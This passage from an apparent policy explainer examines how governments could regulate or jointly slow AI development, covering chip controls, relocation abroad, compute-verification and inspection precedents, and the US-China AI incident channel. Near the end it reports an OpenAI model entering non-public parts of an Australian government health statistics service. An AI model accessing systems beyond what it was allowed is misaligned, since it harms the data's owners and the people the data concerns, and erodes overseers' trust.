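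Market access gives regulators even less leverage over a developer that publishes its model's weights, because the developer no longer controls who uses the model. Several leading Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Zhipu, publish theirs. A regulator can forbid local cloud companies from hosting a foreign model, or banks and hospitals from using it. These bans reduce the model's use in the regulated country, but the developer can keep training the next one. Restricting market access also doesn't help against a military project or a model that a company keeps for its own research, since neither is for sale.

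### Can a regulated company move away?

Copying a finished model abroad is quick. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. Moving the training abroad is much slower because it requires tens of thousands of chips and a building with enough electricity to run them, and few countries have either to spare.

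American chip controls make it harder for developers to hide a move abroad. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American developer could still train a model in Malaysia, but the American government would know that the chips were there. The government could make the exemption depend on following American safety rules, though it hasn't done so.

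A law can also apply to companies based on where they are headquartered instead of where their computers are. The November rule treats a firm as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Congress could apply the same test to American developers and regulate their training anywhere in the world. A company would have to move its headquarters and probably many of its staff to avoid such a law, and it might lose American government contracts.

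Governments sometimes try to apply their rules to a company even after it has left the country. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry then began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules. The United States has gone further by restricting individuals. In October 2022 it began requiring its citizens and residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese chip factories, and equipment suppliers withdrew staff within days.

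Regulation is weakest against researchers who leave a regulated firm and start a new company in a country without rules. They would need years and billions of dollars to catch up, unless a foreign government gave them money and chips. The risk from relocation is therefore small during a short slowdown but larger during one that lasts many years.

### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement between states could constrain military projects, unpublished models and new companies, provided each government could tell whether the other was complying. Inspectors would need to check different things depending on what the agreement limited.

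A ban on large training runs is the easiest rule to check. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed, and roughly 45 megawatts of power. Satellite images can reveal a data center of that size but cannot show what it computes. Checking also becomes harder as training methods improve. If the computing needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts would be enough after two years. An agreement that fixed the limit at 10²⁶ operations would soon allow models as capable as those it was meant to prevent.

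Limits on automated AI research would be even harder to verify. Thousands of copies of a model can write code and run small experiments in ordinary data centers, with no single large run to detect. Inspectors would need access to the companies' internal records, which both governments would see as a route to espionage.

Nuclear inspection is a partial model for constraining developers abroad. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, checks a country's records of uranium and plutonium against what its inspectors measure, and uses seals and cameras between visits. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

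A register of AI chips could work in a similar way. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 32,500 of them, or 3.25%, for a forbidden training run. If inspectors pick n chips at random and can tell what each has been doing, the chance of finding at least one of the forbidden chips is

1 − 0.9675ⁿ

With 100 chips the chance is about 96%, but only if all the chips are on the register. If the country trains on smuggled or secretly manufactured chips, the inspectors could examine every registered chip and find nothing.

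Inspectors can miss sites that a country does not declare. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until 1991 while the IAEA inspected its declared sites, and many countries later gave the agency broader access. Inspectors of AI development would also need to determine what a chip has computed, which is still mostly a research problem. Nvidia's new location checks for overseas cloud companies do not show what the chips compute, and China is unlikely to trust a register that an American company runs.

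Supplier controls are the other nuclear precedent. After India's 1974 test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on what they would sell and under what conditions. The controls slowed some weapons programmes, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. AI chips are easier to control in one respect, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

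The nuclear system also has a political basis that AI lacks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep their weapons, and the IAEA's strictest inspections apply to the treaty's other members. An AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China first. The closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. China, however, has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal.

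### How Chinese officials and experts see a slowdown

Chinese officials object above all to a slowdown designed to preserve the American lead. In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's proposal by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the newspaper that AI governance should not lock in existing advantages, and the industry analyst Ma Jihua said that the United States would not constrain China's progress. A state newspaper has reason to choose experts who agree with the government, so their comments are better evidence of the official position than of what Chinese researchers think.

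Some prominent Chinese scientists have been more willing to accept limits. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several Chinese colleagues joined Western researchers in Beijing in proposing "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The Chinese scientists advise their government but do not speak for it.

Chinese officials could hardly defend joining a plan that preserves the American lead and tightens chip controls on China. China might accept equal limits more readily, but the United States would then have to give up its aim of staying ahead. When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries in November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded by opposing closed and exclusive groups, according to the China News Service report *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

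### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss AI accidents, but not a slowdown. Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to 第一财经's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Officials had already met separately on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

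Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to make the dialogue permanent and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round would take place on 27 November.

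Bessent also expects to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. China's public summary did not mention this exchange. The exchange would be the part of the dialogue closest to safety review, since common tests would let each government judge the other's results. Exchanging methods would not oblige either side to use them.

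Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement is broader than the one President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons but appeared in an official account of their meeting. In Shenzhen, Xi also called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States announced its rule on rented chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed.

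The incident channel still lacked basic details in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after a warning. Without such rules, one side could mistake the other's accident for an attack.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who disagree about which incidents would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, and the company found no sign that it had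 accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the incident could have triggered a warning under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's.

Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits now. He still sees some value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

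Triolo adds that neither government can warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of, so both would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, only state laws require this so far. Until Congress passes a federal reporting law, the federal government will depend on those states, or on the companies themselves, to learn of an accident in time to warn China.
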